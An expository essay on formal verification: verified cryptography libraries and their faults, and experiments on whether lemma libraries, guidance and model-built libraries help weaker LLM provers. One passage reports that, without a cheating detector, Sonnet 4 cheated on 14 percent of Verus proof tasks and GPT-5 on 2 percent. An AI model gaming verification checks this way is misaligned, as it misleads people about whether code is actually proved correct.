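Elliptic-curve cryptography does arithmetic modulo a large prime. For speed, designers often choose a prime of the form p = 2ᵏ − c, where c is small. Curve25519 uses 2²⁵⁵ − 19. To reduce a large number modulo p, a program can write it as a + 2ᵏb. Since 2ᵏ = p + c, this equals a + cb plus a multiple of p, so the program can replace it with the much smaller a + cb. For example, if k is 5 and c is 3, then p is 29. In that case, 100 = 4 + 32 × 3 becomes 4 + 3 × 3 = 13, which is the remainder when 100 is divided by 29.

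The derivation holds for every k and c, so nobody has to repeat it for 2¹³⁰ − 5, the prime in the authentication method Poly1305. Fiat-Crypto, written in Rocq, relies on such general proofs. The user gives it a prime, the computer's word size and the operations required. Fiat-Crypto then splits the numbers into machine words, checks that no intermediate result can overflow, and writes out the code. A chart by Cryspen (2023) lists versions in C, Rust and Go.

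Supporting a new prime that suits an existing method takes one run of the program and no new proof. If the prime's form doesn't suit an existing method, an expert first has to verify a different general method. A new curve over an already supported prime can reuse the verified arithmetic, but somebody still has to verify the formulas for adding points on the curve.

Project Everest used the same approach for whole protocols, including Noise, a family of 59 related methods for setting up an encrypted connection. About 40,000 lines of generic code and proof cover all 59 and could produce more than three million lines of C for several hundred implementations. The approach saves less work when F\* has to recheck each generated version, as it does for a public-key encryption standard with 24 combinations of algorithms. Z3 usually completed the recheck automatically. When it didn't, somebody had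 to print the generated program, repair the proof, and work out how to change the generic version.

A generator can also spare provers from verifying code in its most difficult form. OpenSSL's fastest routine for AES-GCM, the encryption behind most web traffic, interleaves encryption, authentication and memory access so tightly that one Everest researcher spent two days wrongly convinced that it failed in a corner case. The team later verified a cleaner version with a third as many lines of proof, then rearranged it for speed using transformations they had proved correct. Some of the rearranged versions ran up to 27 percent faster than OpenSSL's.

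EverParse bears most directly on weaker provers. Microsoft's researchers and Windows engineers designed an input language for it that C programmers can use. EverParse turns a few lines describing a data format into many lines of verified C that parse it. Since 2021, this code has checked the headers of every message entering or leaving Azure's network virtualization software. A programmer with no training in proof can obtain a verified parser this way, which is an instance of premise 2 where the weaker provers are people. But when the input language cannot describe a format, somebody has to extend the generator and its proof.

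Before they could deploy EverParse, its developers had to make one such extension. They proved that a generated parser never reads the same part of a message twice, because an attacker could change the data between reads. Building this kind of generator takes a high level of expertise, according to Brzuska and colleagues, so EverParse fits the proposal that experts should do the hard part once.

### Faults at the edge of the proofs

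*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews the faults found in nine years of HACL\*, which Bhargavan helped create. Users most often found faults in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms, a little over one percent of the generated code. Twice, the specification was wrong and the team had to change both the code and the proofs.

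Bhargavan is now chief research scientist at Cryspen, whose libcrux library has attracted more criticism. libcrux combines verified Rust code with unverified wrappers and is still in pre-release. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that it produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of ARM computer. The cause was unverified code that replaced a processor instruction one of the machines lacked. Bhargavan acknowledged introducing the mistake, which was in code that never ran on his test machines.

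Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) recounts that case and adds five more faults in libcrux and Cryspen's related library hpke-rs. The firm sells security audits and has since published a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has a stake in the dispute, but its reports quote the code. The most important faults from its posts are these:

| Fault | Where it was | Effect |
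|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments in a substitute instruction | Unverified platform code | Wrong keys and signatures on some computers |
| 32-bit counter returns to zero | Unverified code in hpke-rs | Nonces repeat after 4.3 billion messages |
| No check for an all-zero secret | Unverified code in hpke-rs | An attacker can make the session key predictable |
| Decryption error causes a crash | Unverified wrapper around a verified routine | One malformed message stops the program |
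| Signature limit about twice too high | Unverified part of ML-DSA | Accepts signatures that the standard rejects |
| Count checked one step too late | Unverified part of ML-DSA | Accepts malformed signatures |
| Two wrong formulas | ML-KEM specification | None on the running code |
| A false lemma | ML-KEM proof that the default build skipped | None on the running code |
| Multiplication defined as squaring | Specification for ML-DSA proofs | None on the running code |

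ML-KEM and ML-DSA are standard methods for key exchange and digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. The repeating nonce in hpke-rs is the mistake from the `seal` example. A proof of the calling code against such a contract would have exposed it, but hpke-rs has none.

Other items on Symbolic Software's list are less serious. One mistake in key generation reduced the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many for an attacker to try.

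The fault in the signature limit was close to verified code. With ML-DSA's smallest parameters, the numbers in a valid signature must stay below 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that libcrux compared them with 262,066 instead. The signature format can't represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never fail. Cryspen had marked 27 modules for verification, including the low-level arithmetic, but not the code that decides whether a signature is valid. The company fixed this fault and the miscounted one on 4 March 2026 and credited the person who found them.

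On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan responded to the first reports by saying that faults had appeared repeatedly in unverified components and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software disputed this the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen by the later name CE Labs and describes the faults in ML-KEM's specification and proof. Cryspen's documentation marked the affected modules as verified, but its default build accepted their proofs without running them.

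Bhargavan's statement holds for the faults in that post if "code" means the program that users run, since that program was correct. It is misleading if readers take "verified" to mean that a machine had checked every proof marked as complete. Symbolic Software also overstates its case when it claims that one wrong formula differs from the standard on every input at all five settings it lists. At the fifth, both formulas turn 0 into 0.

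The two groups of faults affect different adopters. Mistakes in the unverified wrappers harm a company that only runs libcrux, but an error in the ML-KEM specification does not harm it directly. A new proof that cites the specification would inherit the wrong formula, even if the code runs perfectly. Reusing contracts makes later proofs easier, but those proofs then depend on definitions that running the code may never test.

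*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) raises the total for Cryspen's libraries to 13 faults, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software and once wrote part of EverParse, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. The two projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented what they had verified and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. Cryspen has since revised its documentation, and its *Security Policy* promises that, from February 2026, every release that fixes a bug will have a public advisory.

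Verification has also exposed faults in other people's code. Cryspen's researchers were verifying ML-KEM when a rule against dividing secret numbers led them to a timing leak in widely used implementations, according to slides from the OpenSSL Conference. Division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so an attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. The rule covers only the source code, so the proof doesn't rule out leaks that a compiler introduces.

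### Why cryptography is a favourable case

A cryptographic routine usually has a short mathematical definition in a published standard, and different programs must follow the same standard to communicate. A verified version can therefore replace an unverified one in many products, and its proof stays relevant for years. In the break-even formula, this means many uses and less upkeep from changing specifications. The routines are also small enough to verify, and the effort is justified because a tiny mistake can expose everything they protect.

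Programmers already expect to get cryptography from specialists, and Brzuska and colleagues say the common advice against writing one's own made verified libraries easier to adopt. Speed mattered at least as much, because many companies would not have considered a slower library, however strong its proof.

Other software seldom has such a clear specification. For some of Microsoft's proprietary data formats, proofs could begin only after substantial work to find out what the existing program was supposed to accept. Even within web security, Project Everest had more success with individual routines than with whole protocols. It never attempted HTTPS. It also did not finish verifying its code for the TLS handshake, which sets up a secure connection, although the team had a detailed security proof on paper and a large library of verified cryptography to build on.

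## Whether a library makes up for a weaker prover

EverParse lets programmers with no training in proof obtain verified parsers, but it is a single tool with a narrow purpose. Premise 2 is the more general claim that a library lets a weaker prover finish proofs it would otherwise fail. Testing this means giving the same tasks to a weaker and a stronger prover, each with and without the library.

### Taking the experts' lemmas away

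*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a key-value store. Their developers had verified these systems with Verus, which sends proof obligations to the solver Z3. Each task is to prove one function correct. On average, a task has 498 lines of specification, and the developers' proof takes 54 lines.

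To make a task, Yang and colleagues copied a function and everything it depends on into one file and deleted all the proofs. The experts had used helper lemmas in 460 of the 849 tasks. In the normal version of these tasks, the file keeps the statement of each lemma, as in this simplified example:

```rust
proof fn skip_keeps_other_values(s: Seq<int>, v: int)
    requires s.len() > 0, s[0] != v
    ensures  s.skip(1).contains(v) == s.contains(v)
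{ /* proof removed; Verus assumes the lemma holds */ }
```

The lemma states that dropping the first item of a list doesn't change whether the list contains v, if the first item isn't v. The model can cite it without proving it. The no-lemma version deletes the statement as well, so the model has to think of any intermediate fact it needs, prove it, and then finish the original proof. This version keeps only the lemmas that contain axioms, since a task could be impossible without them.

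In one respect this is more help than a library gives, because experts chose the lemmas for that proof and the model doesn't have to search for them. It is also narrower, since both versions keep the definitions and Verus's standard library and the experiment measures only what the project's own lemmas contribute.

### Percentage points and odds

Yang and colleagues ran two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, on both versions of the 460 tasks:

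| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with lemmas | 71% | 92% |
| Success without lemmas | 57% | 87% |
| Percentage points lost | 14 | 5 |
| Odds of success with lemmas | 2.4 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Odds of success without lemmas | 1.3 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Factor by which the odds fell | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The weaker model lost almost three times as many percentage points as the stronger one, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell by about the same factor for both. The difference between the two factors, 1.8 and 1.7, is within rounding error, since the factor for Opus could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9.

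The two scales give different results because Opus has little room to improve. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises a success rate of 50 percent to 64 percent, but it raises 90 percent only to 94 and 1 percent only to 1.8. The same help therefore adds the most percentage points for a prover in the middle of the range.

The lemmas gave Sonnet about 64 extra proofs and Opus about 23, so the gain in percentage points is the useful measure for someone who uses Sonnet and wants more functions verified. The change in odds is a fairer way to compare provers that start from different levels, and it gives no sign that the weaker model benefits more. In the earlier 12-step example, lemmas cut the weaker prover's work by a factor of 256 and the stronger prover's by 2.3. Sonnet and Opus show no gap like that, perhaps because both can read Verus's error messages and break up a proof themselves.

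Premise 2 also requires that Sonnet with lemmas can do work that would otherwise take Opus. It could do only part of that work. Opus proved 87 percent of the tasks without lemmas, while Sonnet proved 57 percent without them and 71 percent with them, so the lemmas closed 14 points of the 30-point gap.

### What the lemmas save

The financial case is better. Opus spent an average of $52 and 31 minutes on each no-lemma task. Yang and colleagues compare this with averages of $13.65 and 15 minutes with lemmas provided, but those averages cover all 849 tasks, including the 389 whose original proofs used no helper lemmas. If those 389 had cost nothing, the other 460 would have averaged $25. Removing the lemmas therefore at least doubled the average cost of using Opus, and the true factor is probably between two and four.

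By the same reasoning, Sonnet with lemmas cost at most about $10.40 a task. Dividing cost by success rate, as in the c/p formula, gives at most $15 per finished proof, compared with $60 for Opus without lemmas. When Sonnet can finish the proof, a cheaper model with lemmas therefore costs much less than a stronger model alone. These figures exclude the cost of the experts' time.

Weaker provers do not always gain more from lemmas. In Anvil Controller, the hardest project, lemmas helped the stronger model, Opus, more than the weaker one, Sonnet. The project verifies software that manages clusters of computers. Its tasks average 2,037 lines of specification, and its experts relied on long chains of lemmas. Opus proved 83 percent of 63 tasks with lemmas and 41 percent of 58 without them, while Sonnet proved 37 and 19 percent. Without lemmas, the success rate was 42 points lower for Opus and 18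 points lower for Sonnet, and the odds of success were lower by factors of about seven and 2.5. The five tasks that are in only one of the sets are too few to change this result.

Many of these proofs need an invariant stronger than the property to be proved, much like "good" in Buss's construction. When an expert's lemma supplies that invariant, Opus can usually finish the proof, but Sonnet usually still fails. Without the lemmas, Opus spent $96 per task on this project and gave up on one after spending more than $500.

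### When the weaker model has the lemmas and still fails

OpenAI's o4-mini, the weakest model in the study, proved 17 percent of the 849 tasks with a general coding agent, although it had the experts' lemmas wherever they existed. It often wrote invalid Verus code or cited nonexistent lemmas.

o4-mini did much better, at 41 percent, with an agent that Yang and colleagues built for Verus. The agent chooses among more than 16 specialised routines, for methods such as induction and bit-vector arithmetic, and gives the model detailed instructions for each. It raised GPT-5's score from 50 to 56 percent but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81 to 67, partly because it forced Sonnet to work in small steps. The expertise built into the agent thus helped the weakest model most. This result is closer to what premise 2 predicts than the result of the lemma experiment, though o4-mini still finished well behind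 the other models.

Stronger models can also fail to make good use of the lemmas they are given. One operating-system project hides some definitions and supplies lemmas about them instead, much as the modal logic library does. Sonnet tended to keep trying to see the hidden definitions, although the lemmas were enough. *ExVerus* (2026) describes another failure, in a file of 4,179 lines with six lemmas about how a system behaves over time. The agent cited the right lemma but never proved its precondition, that each step of the system preserves a certain property.

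A single run may understate what a cheap model can do. Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini with their own agent three times on 100 random tasks. It proved 41, 39 and 39 tasks, and 56 in at least one run. If every task had a 40 percent chance of success each time, three runs would prove about 78, and if the same tasks succeeded every time, they would prove about 40. Retrying therefore fixes some failures, but many persist. Three runs cost about $2 a task, compared with $5.61 for one run of Sonnet with the general agent. The model had the lemmas in every run, so these results don't show whether a lemma lets it prove a task it otherwise couldn't or only lowers the cost of proving one it already could.

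Verus's standard library is closer to the kind of library the argument is about, because its developers wrote it without knowing these tasks. Together with a program that detects cheating, it let GPT-5 prove 26 percent more tasks, Sonnet 4 prove 24 percent more and Sonnet 4.5 prove 9 percent more. The gains are again similar when measured in odds, which rose by factors of 1.5 to 1.7. The detector complicates the comparison, since without it Sonnet 4 cheated on 14 percent of tasks. GPT-5 cheated on only 2 percent, so most of its gain probably came from the library.

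Help with one particular proof can have a much larger effect. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 17 proofs that human experts had left unfinished, but it proved only six of the same functions from scratch. Having o4-mini start a proof and Sonnet finish it worked badly. On the two tasks that Yang and colleagues tried, this cost $13.70 and $18.20, while Sonnet alone cost $0.81 and $14.70.

Training can also strengthen a cheap model. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on Verus proofs. With 100 attempts per task and no debugging, the model proved 39 percent of the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, up from 10 percent before training. That change is far larger than the one the lemmas made for Sonnet or Opus, though the test conditions differ.

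No results on this benchmark appear to be public for frontier models newer than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes a public ranking for the benchmark but lists no scores. The newest model Yang and colleagues tested is the open-weight Qwen3.5, which scored 25 percent with the general agent and 45 percent with their own. Lemmas could hardly help a newer frontier model much on the normal tasks, where Opus already scores 94 percent, so Anvil Controller would be a more informative test.

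### A library that only some models can use

In a test of physics problems, large general models gained far more from a library than small models did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, built PhysLib, a Lean library of physical units and laws, and gave eight models 16 attempts at each of 200 problems. These are five of the results:

| Model | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib |
|---|---|---|
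| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.0% | 13.0% |

The problem statements use PhysLib's units, so Lean would have to load the library in both conditions. The comparison therefore presumably varies whether the model could read the library.

The last two models are small and trained specifically to write Lean proofs. They scored highest without the library but gained only three points from it, while the large general models gained between 11 and 32.5. Which models are weaker provers therefore depends on whether they have the library. The general models probably gained more because they are better at reading and applying unfamiliar definitions. If so, a small model may need training on a new library as well as access to it.

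### Guidance from one model to others

Advice is easier to share than a library, because any language model can read it. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop written guidance for translating C programs into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proving them correct. The guidance covers workflow, tool use and error handling.

The system starts from failed attempts and discards those where the task was unprovable or the solver was too weak. It groups the rest by what went wrong, such as a loop invariant that doesn't hold at the start, and compares them with solutions that people have verified. It drafts a general lesson from each group, leaving out the names and constants of the examples, then revises the lesson and retests it on similar cases. A lesson enters the guidance only if it also raises the success rate on separate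 validation tasks without changing what the programs do.

The finished guidance raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on 100 test programs from 17 to 66 percent. Jia and colleagues then gave the same text to GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Coder in a different agent. All five improved, by between 15.3 and 43.7 percentage points. The guidance transferred most clearly to models that already did moderately well. The weakest models still scored low, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the models' failure to carry out the strategy reliably.

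Part of this pattern may again come from measuring gains in percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success rose by a factor of 9.5. The same factor would take a model from 2 to 16 percent, a gain of 14 points, or from 10 to 51 percent, a gain of 41 points. The spread in points is therefore weak evidence that some models used the guidance better than others.

Some of the guidance is also about translation and has little to do with proof. In one example, a C program aborts if a pointer is null. A rival method's guidance is to reproduce that branch in Dafny, while VeriSkill's is to leave it out. The low scores without guidance also suggest that translation accounts for some of the difficulty. The programs come from DafnyBench, whose original task is to restore missing proof hints in Dafny code, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026)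 reports that the best model solved about 89 percent of it. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 14 percent when it also had to translate the programs from C.

Jia and colleagues also tested two tools for which the model only adds annotations to the C code. Guidance developed for those tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 57.5 to 83.0 percent on one and from 41.7 to 93.0 percent on the other, so guidance can help with proofs too. But they used only Dafny to test whether guidance transfers to other models.

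Work done once with a strong model can help cheaper models that had no part in it, which is relevant to the argument about libraries. Without the repeated retesting, Opus 4.8's score with the guidance fell from 57.3 to 36.0 percent. A lemma library would also need this kind of testing, because a true lemma can still be useless. With guidance, unlike with a library, a model still has to write every invariant and lemma itself, and no kernel can check whether the guidance is right.

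### A strong model's lemmas in a weaker prover

The most direct test of whether a library built once can make up for a weaker prover would have a strong model write lemmas while working on one set of theorems. Experimenters would then give those lemmas to a cheaper language model and compare its results on other theorems with those of the strong model working without the lemmas. No published experiment appears to do exactly this. The idea has already been tried with ordinary programs. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), GPT-4 wrote Python functions that the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then used.

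Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) came closest to testing whether a library makes up for a weaker prover, in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*. Their weaker prover was CoqHammer, a proof automation tool for Rocq that uses no language model. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet prove theorems in plain words, turn the steps into general lemmas and prove the lemmas in Rocq. CoqHammer then used these lemmas on theorems that Claude had not worked on.

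A lemma stating only that x¹ = x let CoqHammer prove that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x by rewriting the two sides as x¹⁺ⁿ and xⁿ⁺¹. People normally prove this theorem by induction, which CoqHammer cannot do. About 43 percent of the improvement was on theorems that people had proved by induction.

The results, out of 2,394 theorems, favour the weaker prover on both scales:

| Prover | Without the lemmas | With the lemmas | Factor by which the odds rose |
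|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 880 | 998 | 1.23 |
| Agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,128 | 1,158 | 1.05 |
| Agent using both | 1,401 | 1,457 | 1.10 |

Claude gained little from the lemmas, which makes sense because it had written them itself. Even with the lemmas, CoqHammer proved fewer theorems than Claude did without them. The lemmas also came from the same four projects as the test theorems, which made them more likely to be relevant.

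Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026), in *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, removed that advantage. They took lemmas from work on Rocq's standard library and tested them on theorems from the four projects. With the 2,977 new lemmas, CoqHammer proved 1,595 of the 6,199 theorems, up from 1,592. It proved 50 more in the CompCert compiler and 47 fewer in the other three projects. CoqHammer considers a limited number of lemmas for each goal, so the new ones may have displaced better ones.

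Tactics transferred much better. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote tactics based on the standard library's proofs. The researchers discarded any tactic that didn't compile or that changed the goal at fewer than 10 percent of the positions where they tried it. CoqHammer then proved 1,950 theorems with GPT-5.2's tactics and 1,972 with DeepSeek's. Some of the gain may reflect extra search time, because CoqHammer normally stops after 20 seconds but the combined search could run for ten minutes.

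DeepSeek's tactics cost $109 to produce, or about 29 cents for each additional theorem in this test, while GPT-5.2's cost $1,420, or about $4. GPT-5.2 produced almost three times as many usable tactics, but the result was slightly worse, so a model that writes more tactics doesn't necessarily build a better library.

The tactics also reduced the work left for a language model. On a sample of 200 theorems, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 proved 71 by itself, 101 with CoqHammer, and 111 with both CoqHammer and DeepSeek's tactics. With both, it used 43 percent fewer tokens than it did by itself, though CoqHammer without the tactics accounted for most of that reduction.

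## Lemma libraries built by language models

People wrote most of the libraries described so far, and their time makes up much of F, the term for building the library in the break-even formula. If language models could write good libraries, F would fall sharply. Models can write true lemmas in bulk, since a proof assistant rejects any whose proofs fail. But writing lemmas that help with proofs in other projects is harder, as the CoqHammer experiments showed.

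### LEGO-Prover's 22,532 lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an early attempt, which used ChatGPT to write Isabelle proofs. Two sets of processes ran in parallel. One, the prover, took a problem with an ordinary written proof, split that proof into steps, and stated lemmas that might help. It then retrieved similar lemmas from the library and wrote a complete formal proof, in which it could copy, imitate or ignore each retrieved lemma.

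Meanwhile, the evolver tried to prove the lemmas that the prover requested. It also rewrote stored lemmas in four prescribed ways meant to make them useful for other problems. Any lemma that Isabelle accepted went into the library unless it was nearly identical to an existing one. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, about half of them rewrites.

The benchmark was miniF2F, a set of 488 problems mostly at high-school competition level. With 50 attempts at each of the 244 validation problems, the prover solved 50.4 percent with the library and 47.1 percent without it, a difference of eight problems. Removing the library also meant switching off the evolver, so the version without a library used much less computation.

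In a longer run, retrieved lemmas helped with 24 percent of the 135 validation problems solved, and about half of those proofs copied a lemma directly. In the paper's example of copying, the problem amounts to showing that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x, and the retrieved lemma is exactly that inequality. The evolver wrote 71 percent of the copied lemmas in response to requests from the prover, so it may have written many of them for the same problems whose proofs copied them.

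### Use and reuse

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) reran the system and distinguished using a lemma from reusing it. A prover uses a lemma when it appears in one proof and reuses it when it also appears in the proof of a second problem. Reuse is direct if the proof contains the lemma itself and soft if it contains an altered version.

Three runs with GPT-4o-mini on miniF2F's 244 test problems produced 189 proofs. A retrieved lemma appeared word for word in 13 of them, and its name appeared in 47, or 25 percent. The original paper, which also counted use, reported a similar 24 percent. No lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems. One lemma's name did, but in a faulty step that an automatic correction routine replaced before Isabelle accepted the proof. Runs with GPT-4o and o3-mini on parts of the test set produced 84 more proofs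 and no direct reuse of either kind.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for soft reuse, in which a proof borrows parts of a lemma, by measuring how much of the lemma would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, in the proof. Retrieved lemmas matched single proofs better than other lemmas from the same library did, so the prover was borrowing from them. They had no such advantage when the test was whether a lemma matched two different proofs.

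They also compared costs with Draft, Sketch and Prove, a simpler method that turns the written proof directly into an Isabelle proof. An attempt by LEGO-Prover cost about six times as much with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. These are four of their six comparisons:

| Model and share of the test set | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
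|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, a tenth | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, a tenth | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage with the two stronger models disappears at equal cost. This comparison may stop LEGO-Prover before its library has had time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran the simpler method until it had spent as much as LEGO-Prover's full run. The simpler method stayed level or ahead. The evidence is weakest for o3-mini, the one reasoning model they tried, because they could not afford the longer run, the equal-cost comparison allowed LEGO-Prover only four attempts per problem, and they used only a tenth of the test set, about 24 problems.

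*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found no direct reuse in LEGO-Prover. It also found none outside formal proof in TroVE, a system that writes Python functions and keeps them in a toolbox. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) suggests that sampling more answers from the model can sometimes match or beat building a toolbox. Anyone who claims that a model-built library works therefore has to show that later proofs reuse it and that the gain doesn't come only from extra computation.

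### How DreamProver builds a small library

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, tried to meet the first of these requirements by keeping far fewer lemmas and choosing them more carefully. Their system builds a separate Lean library for each field of mathematics, usually from about 100 training problems. It starts with an empty library and repeats the following steps five times:

1. **Prove.** A language model tries to prove each training problem directly, with the current library in its prompt.
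2. **Decompose.** If that fails, the model writes a proof sketch with gaps and turns each gap into a separate theorem. The system checks that the sketch and the separate theorems fit together into a proof of the original problem.
3. **Cluster.** The model describes the collected theorems in plain words, and a standard algorithm groups those with similar descriptions.
4. **Abstract.** For each group, the model proposes lemmas that could help to prove its members. The system discards a lemma whose structure doesn't closely resemble any theorem in the group.
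5. **Prune.** The system removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the lemmas that earlier rounds used least. Fewer than 100 lemmas remain.
6. **Verify.** The model has to prove each new lemma in Lean before it can enter the library.

After the fifth round, the model uses the finished library on problems it has not seen. It first tries to prove each problem directly and, if that fails, breaks it down once. The whole library fits in the prompt, so DreamProver does not need premise selection.

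The lemmas it keeps are mostly well-known theorems in a clean form. One of them, Titu's lemma, states that for positive a, b and c,

(x + y + z)²/(a + b + c) ≤ x²/a + y²/b + z²/c.

One of the unseen problems was to prove that a/p + b/q + c/r ≥ 1 for positive a, b and c, where p = √(a² + 8bc), q = √(b² + 8ca) and r = √(c² + 8ab). Let S = ap + bq + cr. The model's proof applies the lemma twice. With a, b and c as the numerators and ap, bq and cr as the denominators, the lemma gives (a + b + c)²/S ≤ a/p + b/q + c/r. With ap, bq and cr as the numerators and a, b and c as the denominators, it gives S² ≤ (a + b + c)(ap² + bq² + cr²). The last factor equals a³ + b³ + c³ + 24abc, which is at most (a + b + c)³, so S is at most (a + b + c)². Therefore (a + b + c)²/S is at least 1, and so is a/p + b/q + c/r.

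### Results and reuse by field

Zhang and colleagues compared DreamProver with Hilbert, an agent that also breaks theorems into parts but keeps no lemmas from one problem to the next. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the main model, they obtained these results:

| Field | Problems | Model alone | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 154 | 56 | 89 | 104 |
| Number theory | 106 | 15 | 16 | 37 |
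| Combinatorics | 43 | 12 | 17 | 26 |

DreamProver also outperformed Hilbert in all three fields with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In plane geometry, where Mathlib lacks the specialised axioms and theorems, GPT-5.3-Codex solved one of the competition problems on its own and 14 with DreamProver.

Unlike LEGO-Prover, DreamProver reused its lemmas on new problems. Its proofs of unseen problems used 35 of 41 library lemmas in inequalities, 29 of 75 in number theory, and 19 of 39 in combinatorics, an average of 58 percent across the three fields. About 71 percent of the finished proofs contained at least one library lemma.

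Most of the heavy reuse was in inequalities, where the 35 lemmas were used 93 times in total. The 29 number-theory lemmas were used only 37 times, so at least 21 of them were used just once. Each of these still helped with a problem that wasn't involved in creating it, which is more than Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found for LEGO-Prover. But a lemma with one later use is unlikely to save as much work as it took to build.

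### The library's share of the gain

For inequalities, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.3-Codex with worse libraries and with none:

| Library | Problems solved, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Refined over five rounds | 104 |
| Built in a single round | 76 |
| Built in a single round, with retrieval similar to LEGO-Prover's | 61 |
| None | 55 |
| Built in a single round without clustering | 53 |

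Without clustering, the library became too large for the model to find the useful lemmas, and the model did no better than with no library. The difference between 53 and 55 is too small to show that the oversized library hurt performance.

Without its library, DreamProver solved 55 inequalities using only a model and scaffolding (instructions, retries and decomposition). GPT-5.3-Codex solved 56 when simply prompted for a proof 32 times, so the scaffolding alone added nothing, and the library seems to account for the whole gain to 104. Better scaffolding can produce much of the same gain, though, since Hilbert solved 89 without a lasting library. Hilbert also used Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean proofs that solved 61 of these problems by itself.

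The result that bears most directly on weaker provers comes from 122 problems in machine-learning theory:

| Model | Alone | With DreamProver | Factor by which the odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 85 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 59 | 95 | 3.8 |

The weaker model with DreamProver beat the stronger model alone by 26 problems. It also gained more from DreamProver than the stronger model did, even when the gains are measured in odds. Premise 2 predicts this. Extra computation is unlikely to be the main reason, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced only about a quarter more output per problem with DreamProver than alone. When working alone, both models also had the relevant axioms and theorems in their prompts.

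However, DreamProver also gives a model error messages and a way to break problems down, and Zhang and colleagues report no run on these problems with this scaffolding but without the library. The results on the inequalities suggest that scaffolding matters more for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gemini solved nine of them alone and 71 inside Hilbert. The comparison of 85 with 59 therefore shows what a library and scaffolding can do together for a weaker model, but the library's share is unknown.

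Zhang and colleagues label each result with a single model, but they also write that DreamProver learns the library only once in each field, so it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro built the library it used or received one built by a stronger model. Only the second case would support the proposal to have a strong model do the hard part once. DreamProver also learned the library from easier problems in the same two Lean projects as the test, which made the lemmas more likely to be relevant.

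Zhang and colleagues report the tokens used to build each library separately from those used to prove theorems with it. If each field had the full 100 training problems, building took 27 percent of DreamProver's total output tokens for inequalities, 38 percent for number theory and 62 percent for combinatorics, where the library was used on the fewest test problems. Even with building included, DreamProver used fewer tokens per finished proof than Hilbert, by 18 percent for inequalities, 59 percent for number theory and 6 percent for combinatorics. Some of Hilbert's tokens came from a smaller model and were probably cheaper.

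The comparison with the model alone is less even, because on inequalities GPT-5.3-Codex used about half as many tokens per problem alone as with the finished library. With the same token budget, it might have solved more than 56 problems.

### Lemmas for one program at a time

Discovered lemmas can help considerably in program verification, even when nobody keeps them. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents LemmaNet, an agent that uses GPT-5.2 to write Rocq proofs of verification conditions for C programs.

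One example is a Linux kernel function that reads a string two characters at a time. The property to prove is that the reading position is never before the start of the string. A person can see this at once, because the position only moves forward. But the tool that generates the verification condition turns the property into a long formula about memory blocks, offsets and integer sizes, and the original idea is hard to recognise in it.

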